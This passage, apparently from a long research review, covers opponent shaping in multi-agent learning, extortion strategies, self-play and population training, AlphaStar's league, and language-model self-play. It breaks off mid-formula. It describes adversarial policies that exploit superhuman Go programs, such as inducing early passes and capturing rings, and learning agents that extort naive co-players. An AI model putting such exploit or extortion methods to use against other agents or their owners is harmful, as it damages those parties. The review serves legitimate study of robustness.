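The shaping term also contains second derivatives, which are noisy when agents estimate them from sampled games and take a lot of computation for large networks. The LOLA step depends on how a network's weights represent its policy. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) proposed a method meant to fix this flaw. LOLA also accounts for only a step or so of the co-player's learning, although an agent may have to give up reward for many updates before it benefits from that learning.

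### Learning as a longer game

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, avoids the derivatives by treating the co-player's learning as part of the environment. Each move in a longer "meta-game" is the choice of a policy for a whole episode of the original game, and the reward for that move is the episode's return. The co-player updates its policy after each move and starts afresh after 100 moves. An ordinary reinforcement-learning or evolutionary algorithm can learn to play the meta-game without a formula for how the co-player learns.

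Against naive learners, M-FOS learned something less friendly than tit-for-tat. Press and Dyson had shown in 2012 that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix a relationship between the two long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. In an extortion strategy, that relationship is

V₁ − P = χ(V₂ − P)

where P is the payoff from mutual defection and χ is greater than 1. The extortioner's gain over mutual defection is always χ times its partner's. In this report's prisoner's dilemma, it can enforce this by never cooperating after a defection and by cooperating with probability (χ + 3)/(3χ + 1) after the partner has cooperated.

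| χ | Chance of returning cooperation | Extortioner's payoff if the partner always cooperates | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 60% | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 13 | 40% | 3.6 | 1.2 |

A partner that always defects against the extortioner gets a payoff of 1, so a selfish learner that treats the extortioner's behaviour as fixed will learn to cooperate even on the worst of these terms.

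In tests with the same payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used, M-FOS earned −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which earned −2.14. LOLA earned only −1.30 against a naive learner. The naive learner could have earned at least −2 by always defecting, so M-FOS did more than extort it. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then switched between extortion and plain defection faster than the learner could adapt with its small learning steps. When Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with one that found its best response before each episode, M-FOS settled on a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion and earned −0.71.

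M-FOS also scored −0.73 against LOLA, which scored −2.09. This weakens the early sign that no learner could gain by out-anticipating LOLA, but the evidence is mixed because the −0.73 comes from the better of two optimisation methods. With the other, a policy-gradient method, M-FOS and LOLA tied at about −1.03.

Two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate, earning −1.01 each, when Lu and colleagues trained them first against naive learners and then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. They introduced this schedule because training the agents only against each other is unstable and depends heavily on the starting point. M-FOS had access to the co-player's current policy in the small games, but only to past play in the Coin Game.

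### Returning good treatment

Advantage Alignment shapes co-players without simulating their updates or playing a longer game. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) builds on the assumption in *LOQA* (2024) that a co-player chooses an action more often when it expects a higher return from it. An agent can then influence a co-player by changing the return on the co-player's actions. If the co-player does something that helps the agent, the agent should treat the co-player well afterwards so that the helpful action brings the co-player a higher return.

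The method needs only a modified advantage in the ordinary policy gradient. At time t, agent 1 uses

A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ × [ Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k) ] × A₂(t)

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k.

The first term, A₁(t), is the agent's usual advantage. The bracket adds up its past advantages, giving more weight to recent ones. These advantages depend on both agents' actions, so the sum is positive if the interaction has gone better than expected for agent 1, for example because the co-player cooperated. A₂(t) is the co-player's advantage from what happens now, and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sign of the added term depends on both factors:

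| Agent 1's past advantages | Action that helps the co-player | Action that harms the co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | More likely | Less likely |
| Negative | Less likely | More likely |

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and 3 for the co-player, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If agent 1's only past advantage was 2, one step ago, the bracket is 1.8 and the modified advantage is −1 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 3 = 3.86, so the agent learns to cooperate in that situation. If the past advantage was −2 instead, the result is −5.86, and it learns to defect. Reciprocity is explicit in this update, whereas in LOLA it emerges from a second derivative.

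Duque and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how policies are represented, LOLA's shaping term also consists of products of the two agents' advantages. They also prove that the added term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium. Like potential-based shaping, Advantage Alignment therefore preserves existing equilibria, including mutual defection, but can change which one the learners reach.

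In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. A negotiation game showed how this method differs from changing the payoffs. Agents trained to maximise their combined reward cooperated with each other but never learned to retaliate, so selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents also cooperated with each other, but they resisted exploitation by an agent that always defected.

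Duque and colleagues then tried a harder test, Commons Harvest Open, in which seven agents see only their surroundings and share apple bushes that stop regrowing if the agents pick them bare. Five copies of the tested agent played alongside two exploiters. The best of ten Advantage Alignment training runs scored 1.63 on a scale where random play scores 0. The best alternative scored 0.94.

With more than two agents, the formula adds one shaping term for each co-player. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied this version to simulated companies and investors facing climate risk, where it produced more total wealth than the other training methods. The original simulation did not behave like a social dilemma, so they first had to make spending on climate mitigation 70 times as effective. The formula is also simple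 enough to be practical for much larger networks, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train language models.

Advantage Alignment still has to estimate the co-player's advantage, which requires knowing the co-player's rewards, and rival owners might not disclose those. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Leonardos and Du (2026) search for a learning rule automatically instead of deriving one. The rule they found works without access to the co-player's policy or weights, yet it behaves like opponent shaping. It ranked first in their tournament, both on average score and in self-play.

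### How extortion turns into cooperation

LOLA agents cooperate with each other, while M-FOS agents extort naive learners and cooperate with each other only after a special training schedule. Meulemans and colleagues explain both results in three steps. They compare naive learners with learning-aware agents, which observe a co-player over many episodes and so can see it learn.

When a learning-aware agent faces only naive learners, its best policy is a form of extortion, and it finds this policy even if it starts out always defecting. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Press and Dyson's formula fit the policies from 64 training runs well but did not fit random policies.

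When two such extortioners meet, neither can gain from extortion. If both use χ = 3 in the game above, each payoff must exceed 1 by three times as much as the other does, which is possible only if both are exactly 1. An agent that always cooperated with the other extortioner would get 1.8 instead. Each therefore learns to cooperate more readily, which increases the other's gain from cooperating, and the two move from extortion to full cooperation.

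In a population that mixes naive and learning-aware agents, the naive learners give learning-aware agents a reason to switch from constant defection to extortion, and the other learning-aware agents give them a reason to switch from extortion to cooperation. Constant mutual defection is not an equilibrium in this population, because a defector could earn more by shaping what the naive learners learn. In 32 runs with exact gradients, learning-aware agents in mixed groups learned to cooperate with each other. In groups without naive learners, they stayed at mutual defection. Policies in those groups did not change between the episodes the agents observed, so the agents had no evidence that treating a co-player differently would change what it learned.

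The same account also explains how LOLA agents behave. A LOLA agent shapes an imagined naive learner that starts with the policy of the actual LOLA co-player. After one or two imagined steps, the learner still resembles that co-player, so both pressures are present. After 20, it has moved too far away, and only the pressure to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed that pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but did badly when they looked 20 steps ahead, because each was trying to extort the other. Adding back some of the ordinary gradient against the actual co-player improved the results.

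Meulemans and colleagues then tested the account without exact gradients, using recurrent networks that had to infer their opponent from the history of play. A naive learner updates its policy from a batch of games played in parallel, so an action in one of B games has only about 1/B of the influence on the update. Their learning rule, COALA-PG, accounts for this by dividing the return from the current episode by B before adding the average return from later episodes. M-FOS omits the division, so with the batches of 16 used in the prisoner's dilemma, it gave the current episode 16 times too much weight relative to later ones, which outweighed the benefits of shaping.

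Each run consisted of 20 episodes of ten rounds, and three quarters of the co-players were naive. Over five training runs, COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners, while groups trained with the M-FOS rule ended up defecting. A single COALA-PG agent was enough to get an M-FOS agent to cooperate. When the two trained together with naive learners, they scored 0.850 and 0.853 in their games with each other, on a scale where mutual cooperation is 1 and mutual defection is 0.

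The results carried over to a small version of the Cleanup game, in which two agents pick apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. The agents can also briefly freeze each other with a beam. COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly with each other and froze each other less often than agents trained by earlier methods. When paired with naive learners, they left more of the cleaning to them, but the naive learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods, because the cleaner river produced more apples.

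Naive learners are needed only as training partners, and Meulemans and colleagues discarded them afterwards, so no owner would have to let its agent be extorted. A harder problem is that two learning-aware agents refrain from extorting each other only as long as neither can observe the other's learning. Meulemans and colleagues expect that a COALA-PG agent would extort a LOLA agent just as it does a naive one, because it could observe every LOLA update while its own updates remained hidden. Owners with the resources for agents that learn over longer periods may therefore extort owners without them.

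## Does self-play keep producing new challenges in games?

Training by self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its previous version has become stronger overall. Critics argue that the agent may also be getting worse against older versions, so that the same few challenges recur. Whether the assumption holds depends on the game and on whether we judge the agent by its average result or its worst.

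### Ranking and circling

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Let φ(v, w) be agent v's score against agent w, for example its chance of winning minus one half. Then

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w)

The function f gives each agent a rating, and the difference between two agents' ratings is the transitive part. The cyclic part, c, averages to zero for every agent across all opponents, so each agent's losses to some opponents offset its wins against others.

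Suppose A beats B in 80% of games, B beats C in 80%, and A and C are even. If an agent's score against an opponent is its win rate minus 0.5, these scores are 0.3, 0.3 and 0. An agent's rating is its average score against everyone, including a 0 against itself, which gives 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C. Based on the ratings alone, A should beat C in 70% of games. Subtracting the rating differences from the scores leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.2.

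The disc game has only the cyclic part. Each agent is a point in a disc of radius 1, and

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

For two points on the rim, this is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w, so an agent beats every rim opponent less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to those less than half a turn behind. With rock at 0°, scissors at 120° and paper at 240°, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each by 0.866.

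The best response to an opponent on the rim is the point a quarter turn clockwise from it, which wins by 1. If self-play starts at rock and finds the best response each time, it goes as follows:

| Round | Agent's position | Score against the previous copy | Score against rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0° (rock) | – | 0 |
| 1 | 270° | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 180° | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 90° | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0° (rock) | 1 | 0 |

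The agent wins every round by the largest possible margin but ends where it began. After three wins, it loses heavily to its original version. Smaller training steps would slow this cycle but not stop it.

### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people play to test skill have a long transitive dimension, along which stronger players beat weaker ones, because practice has to improve results. They also argue that these games have styles that counter one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. They expect style to matter most at middling skill and less near the top, where results depend almost entirely on strength. If height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling, the game is shaped like a spinning top. Self-play might therefore cycle among styles for a while at middling skill,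 but a program that got past the widest part would then improve fairly steadily.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the cycles can be enormous. In its Go example, each strategy uses its first stones to encode its own number. It then reads its opponent's number, looks up the pair in a table prepared beforehand, and wins or deliberately loses as the table dictates. The table can specify any pattern of results, including a single cycle through all the strategies. Half a Go board can encode about 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. These strategies don't consistently try to win, so they rank well below the strongest ones.

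Czarnecki and colleagues' evidence that cycles thin out among strong players comes from experiments, not from the proof. They tested nine games, including Connect Four, StarCraft II and Go on a three-by-three board. For most of the games, they built about 1,000 agents from standard search methods, varying the search depth and random seed and including some that tried to lose. They found the equilibrium mixture of all the agents, set aside the agents in that mixture as the top cluster, and repeated the process with the rest. A large cluster means that many styles at one level counter one another. The clusters were largest at middling strength in the games people play, but in Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing resources that game theorists use as a test case, they kept growing towards the top.

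Czarnecki and colleagues then simulated learning with a fixed number of past opponents. At each step they replaced the oldest opponent with the weakest agent that beat the current set on average. With small sets, learning cycled through the same strategies. Above a critical size, it reached the best strategies in almost every experiment on the games people play. No size was enough in the disc game.

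Human games show the same pattern. *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found most of the cycling among players with middling ratings. It also found cycles among successive copies of a self-play program.

This is good evidence about ordinary play but weaker evidence about strategies nobody would normally use, because a sample of search programs and human players is unlikely to include a strategy that beats one particular champion and loses to nearly everyone else.

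### Training against a population

In population training, an agent trains against a set of varied policies instead of its latest copy. The oldest form, fictitious play, trains each new policy against an equal mixture of all earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts with rock keeps adding paper until paper is about twice as common as rock, at which point scissors becomes the better response. The newest policy keeps changing, but the mixture approaches the equilibrium of one third each. In any two-player zero-sum game, the mixture converges to an equilibrium if each new policy is an exact best response to it.

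Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, choose the mixture more carefully. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method as a loop:

1. Start with one policy for each player, such as random play.
2. Simulate games between all the policies and enter the average results in a payoff table.
3. Solve the table, for example by finding its equilibrium mixture.
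4. Train a new policy against frozen opponents drawn from that mixture.
5. Add the new policy to the set and return to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO starting from rock adds paper. The equilibrium of the two-policy table is to always play paper, so PSRO adds scissors next. The equilibrium is now to play each policy one third of the time. Nothing beats that mixture, so the loop stops with three policies. Self-play is the special case of PSRO in which step 3 puts all the weight on the latest policy.

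Filling in the payoff table with simulated games takes a lot of computation. With 100 policies per player, the table has 10,000 entries for two players and a million for three. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to avoid these simulations, while *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) has language models write the policies as readable programs.

PSRO can also stop too early. If its population consists of rock, paper and scissors policies halfway between the centre and the rim of the disc, their equal mixture draws with every agent, so no new policy can beat it and training ends. Yet policies on the rim would beat a predictable opponent by a larger margin. Against the inner rock, for example, the inner paper wins by 0.22 and the paper on the rim wins by 0.43.

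Balduzzi and colleagues' remedy, the rectified Nash response, trains each policy in the equilibrium mixture only against those it already beats or ties. For example, rock trains against scissors, and the gradient pushes it outwards. Training against paper, which beats it, would push it inwards and make it more like scissors. Each agent therefore builds on its strengths, while others in the population cover its weaknesses.

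The experiments compared four methods on Colonel Blotto, with 10 coins to spread over three areas, and on Differentiable Lotto, a related smooth game. With the same amount of training, the rectified method produced the best populations in both games. Ordinary PSRO and fictitious play came next, with about equal results, and self-play came last.

Self-play did worse partly because the comparison used only its final agent. When Balduzzi and colleagues counted every agent it had produced during training, self-play still came last in Lotto, though by a smaller margin, and came slightly ahead of ordinary PSRO and fictitious play in Blotto. Self-play had therefore produced useful strategies in Blotto and later lost them. The comparison also leaves out the computation needed for the payoff tables. A weakness of the rectified method is that it can fill a population with specialists that each exploit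 a single opponent.

### AlphaStar's league

The largest test of these ideas was DeepMind's AlphaStar, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. StarCraft II is a war game with hidden information, hundreds of action types and many strategies that counter one another. AlphaStar's agents first learned to imitate human games and then trained in a league, a growing collection of frozen past agents.

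The league chooses opponents by how much trouble they cause. If agent A beats opponent B with probability x, the weight on B is

(1 − x)^p

where p sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. With p = 2, opponents that A beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time receive about 1%, 28% and 71% of the games. Agents that are struggling use the weight x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents near their own level, because hopeless games provide almost no gradient.

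The league has three kinds of agent:

- Main agents try to beat everyone. They spend 35% of their games on self-play, 50% on difficult past opponents, and 15% on opponents they have forgotten how to beat and on old exploiters.
- Main exploiters look for flaws in the current main agents. Once they succeed, or run out of time, they restart from the imitation of human play.
- League exploiters look for strategies that beat the whole league, and sometimes restart too.

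DeepMind (2019) compared the exploiters to friends who practise a particular strategy with a player to expose that player's flaws. An exploiter does not need to play well against any other opponent.

Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment, with one map and one of the game's three races:

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
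|---|---|---|
| Latest copy only (self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally (fictitious play) | 1143 | 69% |
| Difficult past versions | 1273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half difficult past versions | 1540 | 71% |

The minimum win rate is an average over the course of training. Self-play came within 21 points of the best rating but did much worse against the past version that was hardest for it to beat, so the rating and the minimum win rate support opposite sides of the dispute. Fictitious play retained more of what it learned but learned slowly, partly because it wasted games on opponents it almost always beat.

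A second experiment added the exploiters:

| League | Main agents' Elo rating | Relative performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | 62% |

The last column compares the leagues' best mixtures of agents, so it measures how hard a league is to exploit. Exploiters improved both measures, but the second far more.

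The full league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Its final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players, and its equilibrium mixture gave most of its weight to recent agents, which suggests that the agents kept improving rather than cycling through the same strategies. But the league started from an imitation of human play that already ranked above 84% of players. Vinyals and colleagues kept penalising the agents for straying too far from it, because simple exploration would almost never discover a new strategy that takes thousands of correct steps.

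Later work suggests that self-play can still run short of new challenges. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a smaller replication, found that league training kept improving the agents but that they used a very limited variety of strategies. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agents. The main agents still had flaws, as shown by the original AlphaStar's losses to human players who used an uncommon early attack.

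Huang and colleagues gave each exploiter a particular strategy to pursue. Some refined the strategies the main agent won with most often, and others practised those it carried out badly. They also trained agents to predict the opponent's hidden plans and rewarded useful scouting. After five days of training, the main agent's win rate against its most difficult opponent was 6% with AlphaStar's method, 21% with the directed exploiters, and 50% when the prediction training and scouting rewards were added. After ten days, in a tournament against every agent from both leagues, the rebuilt AlphaStar won 70% of its games on average and the new method won 84%. Their lowest win rates against any single opponent were 1% and 44%.

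Three professionals then played 20 games each against the final agent, which won 10, 12 and 10 of them. It took a large early lead over all three but won less often as they learned its habits, a decline that a best-of-five match would have been too short to show.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Defenders of self-play could treat StarCraft as a hard case because it has hidden information and obvious counter-strategies. Go should be easier. KataGo, an open-source Go program trained by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, is far stronger than any human in normal games.

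In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves. They started training it against early versions of KataGo and moved on to later ones, so that it would not play games it had no chance of winning.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy with a rule and trained a second adversary, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

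The second adversary won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a superhuman setting, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million. Training the adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Human amateurs beat the adversary easily, so it was not a strong Go player in general. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time.

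The result is a cycle in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Wang and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the expectation that games become more transitive as skill rises. The conflict is clearest in the simplest version of the spinning top, where every strategy beats all those at lower levels. Czarnecki and colleagues also have a looser version, which compares whole clusters of strategies. It allows a weak strategy to beat a strong one occasionally, so it does not assure that a single strong agent is safe.

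It also explains how self-play could miss the flaw for so long. The adversary's strategy is bad against almost every opponent, so self-play gives a copy of KataGo no incentive to use it. KataGo's opponents kept improving, but none of them played this strategy against it.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer win any of 50 games against a new version that used only a little search. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version when it searched 4,096 positions per move.

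Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair again and tried two more. One alternated between training an adversary and training a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each program:

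| Repair | Positions the defender examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Games started from ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All three adversaries still captured rings, but after the repairs, attacks required more compute and were in some cases less reliable. A separate adversary, trained from an earlier starting point, beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096.

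The nine rounds directly tested the autocurriculum, because each side kept setting the other a new problem. The defender learned to beat every earlier adversary, but the new problems were mostly small variations in the size and contents of the ring, and the defender never learned the general lesson that amateurs pick up easily. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them, which limited how many attacks the defender could face.

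The transformer also failed, so convolutional networks are not the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, since playing an identical opponent may discourage exploration, but they acknowledge that the weakness could be common to deep learning in general. The possible remedies they suggest include PSRO and DeepNash, a method that approximates an equilibrium in the board game Stratego.

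### What self-play guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game, on average, against any opponent. For example, playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability never loses on average. An equilibrium Go player that alternates colours would average at least an even score. Self-play provides this protection if it reaches an equilibrium, and under certain learning rules the average strategy over the whole of training does so. KataGo's losses show that it was still far from an equilibrium, despite its strength.

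With three or more players, even an exact equilibrium may not protect a player. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives an example called Offense-Defense. Player 0 can relax or defend, and players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or each other. A successful attack takes 1 from its victim. Defending keeps player 0 safe without lowering its payoff, and mutual attacks between players 1 and 2 cancel out.

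Suppose self-play ends with player 0 relaxing while the other two attack each other. Everyone gets 0, and this is an equilibrium. For example, if player 1 alone switched to attacking player 0, it would gain 1 from player 0 and lose 1 to player 2, so it has no reason to switch. But if player 0 later meets two new opponents who both attack it, it loses 2. Defending carries no penalty and would have protected it, but nothing in training gave it a reason to defend.

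Self-play with more players can also produce strategies that depend on one another. Agents that learn together can coordinate their choices, as drivers do at a traffic light, but an agent loses that coordination when it plays with agents it didn't train with.

MacQueen and Wright identify games in which self-play is still safe. The first condition is that the game is close to a polymatrix game, a sum of separate two-player constant-sum games between pairs of players. The second is that an equilibrium of the whole game is nearly an equilibrium in each pair's game. If the payoffs differ from those of such a sum by at most δ, and no player could gain more than γ by deviating within a pair, then new opponents can cost an agent in an n-player game at most

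(n − 1)γ + 2δ

Offense-Defense is exactly a sum of pairwise games, so δ is 0. Players 1 and 2 could each gain 1 in their pairwise games with player 0, so γ is 1. The bound is therefore 2, which is the amount player 0 can lose.

The theory may help explain why self-play programs beat professionals at multiplayer poker despite having no general guarantee. In a small three-player poker game, MacQueen and Wright found average values of 0.004 for γ and 0.009 for δ among strategies learned by self-play, which gives a bound on losses of about 0.026. The actual losses against other such strategies were smaller. These values do not cover opponents who play entirely differently, and it remains a conjecture that full-size poker has the same structure.

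### What would settle the dispute

There is good evidence both that self-play keeps raising average strength in many two-player games and that it leaves severe weaknesses. It is unclear whether the choice of opponents causes those weaknesses. Researchers could test this by training two Go programs with the same network and amount of computing, one by self-play and one against a population that includes exploiters. They could then train new adversaries against each program, from several starting points, and measure how much computing each adversary needs to win half its games. If the population-trained program took much more computing to beat, the choice of opponents would be the main problem. If both programs took equally little, more varied opponents of this kind would not be enough to fix the weaknesses.

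The nearest existing comparison is in Xiangqi, where Li and colleagues combined PSRO with tree search and trained an approximate best response against the resulting program. That best response won 8.4% of its games, while one trained against an AlphaZero-style program won 25.5%. This favours population training, but both attacks were far less successful than the one on KataGo, so a more thorough search might have found worse flaws in either program.

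A second test would repeat the spinning-top measurements on full-size games, with trained adversaries among the sampled strategies. If a modest population still reached the best strategies, the cycle involving KataGo would be a weakness that better training can fix. If the population had to grow with every new adversary, an agent's ability to beat its previous copy would remain a poor measure of strength at any skill level.

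## Does self-play keep producing new challenges for language models?

The rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a Go program always has a reliable result to learn from. Most tasks people give language models have no such rules. Researchers have tried two ways to have these models train themselves. In one, copies of a model play simple games with fixed rules, in the hope that the skills carry over to other tasks. In the other, a model invents problems and then tries to solve them. Both raise test scores at first, but the gains level off, and the invented problems can become useless within a few rounds.

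### Copies of a model playing games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three two-player zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, three-card Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation over resources. One network plays both sides. On each turn it writes out its reasoning and then its move, and at the end of the game the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1.

Some roles are easier to win from than others. Suppose the first player at tic-tac-toe averages a reward of 0.4 and the second −0.4. SPIRAL keeps a running average reward for each role in each game and subtracts it from the player's reward, so a win worth 1 counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. As with COMA's baseline, the subtraction reduces noise without changing the average update. Without these separate averages, models trained with ordinary policy gradient stopped writing out their reasoning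 within about 200 training steps, and their accuracy on mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model. These are the average scores:

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play on all three games |
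|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models with further training gained 2.0 and 1.4.

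In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen3-4B, which already reasons at length. They trained it on tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, and added a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which partners give each other hints and share a score.

Hanabi gives a reward of 1 for each card played correctly, so a game can contain several rewards. MARSHAL credits each turn with the rewards from that turn onwards, then subtracts the average for that role. If a three-turn game has rewards of 1, 0 and 1, the turns are credited with 2, 1 and 1 before the subtraction. If every turn were instead credited with the game's total of 2, the later turns would get credit for the first card. Using a separate average for each role helped most in the competitive games and made little difference to a model trained on Hanabi, where both partners get similar returns.

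Yuan and colleagues tested the model alone and in two systems that combine several copies of a model. The copies debate each other in one system and cooperate in the other, AutoGen.

| Average over seven benchmarks | Alone | In debate | In AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| Trained with SPIRAL | 63.8 | 73.4 | 80.1 |
| Trained with MARSHAL on all three games | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

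MARSHAL outperforms SPIRAL only when copies of the model work together, which suggests that the model learned something about interaction from the mix of games. The gaps are small, though. The largest single gain, 10 points on the AIME mathematics competition, is three more correct answers out of 30.

### Does the opponent have to improve?

Both projects compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent. In SPIRAL, models that faced an opponent making random moves collapsed. Models that faced a fixed language model improved at first and then levelled off. One of them won none of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite early in training but 62.5% near the end, by which time it had learned to exploit that opponent.

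At three points in training, the self-play model won 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.9% of its games against its own copy from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the challenge kept pace with the model. But a model that had stopped improving, or was cycling through the same strategies, would also win about half its games against a recent copy. Liu and colleagues also report that gains began to level off after extended training.

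MARSHAL gives a clearer comparison between self-play and training against a fixed expert. A model trained on tic-tac-toe against a fixed expert became better at that game than the self-play model, scoring 88.0 to 75.3 when moving first. It did worse on games it had not seen, scoring 12.2 to the self-play model's 29.8 on a harder version of Hanabi. A model trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert scored zero on every other game, which may mean that it could no longer produce valid moves. Self-play therefore preserved general ability but led to less skill in the training game. These scores cover only games, so they do not show that training in mathematics also needs an improving opponent.

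### Why would poker help with mathematics?

Liu and colleagues believe that games teach habits of reasoning. They had another language model, GPT-4.1, label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the trained model worked through cases one by one in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These results are consistent with transfer from games to mathematics, but a model that had learned to write longer and more orderly answers for some other reason might also work through more cases.

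A rival explanation is that almost any reinforcement learning teaches a base model to use abilities it already has, for example by reasoning step by step before it answers. The small gains in models that had already been trained further support this. So does the fact that training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, only 1.1 points below training on all three games. Kuhn poker has only three cards, so it is unlikely to have kept producing new strategic problems for 400 training steps.

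The controls rule out some versions of this explanation. Imitation gave Qwen3-4B-Base 5.7 points of its 10.5-point gain, so exposure to good games explains at most part of it. Doubling the number of imitated games added nothing. Training against random opponents also provided rewards and practice with the format but didn't help, although those runs collapsed, which makes them a poor control.

There is no control with the same amount of reinforcement learning on single-player puzzles. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *Play to Generalize*, in which single-agent training on visual games improved performance in mathematics. Transfer therefore does not require an opponent, and it remains unclear how much an opponent adds.

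### One role proposes and another solves

A fixed game limits what a model can practise. Proposer-solver training removes this limit by having the model write its own problems, much as Alice set tasks for Bob in earlier work on asymmetric self-play. Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, has one language model write and solve short programming tasks, and checks the answers by running the code. R-Zero, from the same year, alternately trains a proposer and a solver on mathematics. Because it has no outside check, it treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

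Many of these systems use group-relative training, which scores each attempt at a problem against the solver's other attempts:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the solver attempts a problem eight times and gets 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt | Sum of all eight, ignoring signs |
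|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the solver learns nothing. The proposer therefore has to aim for problems that the solver sometimes gets right. R-Zero pays the proposer

min(a, 1 − a)

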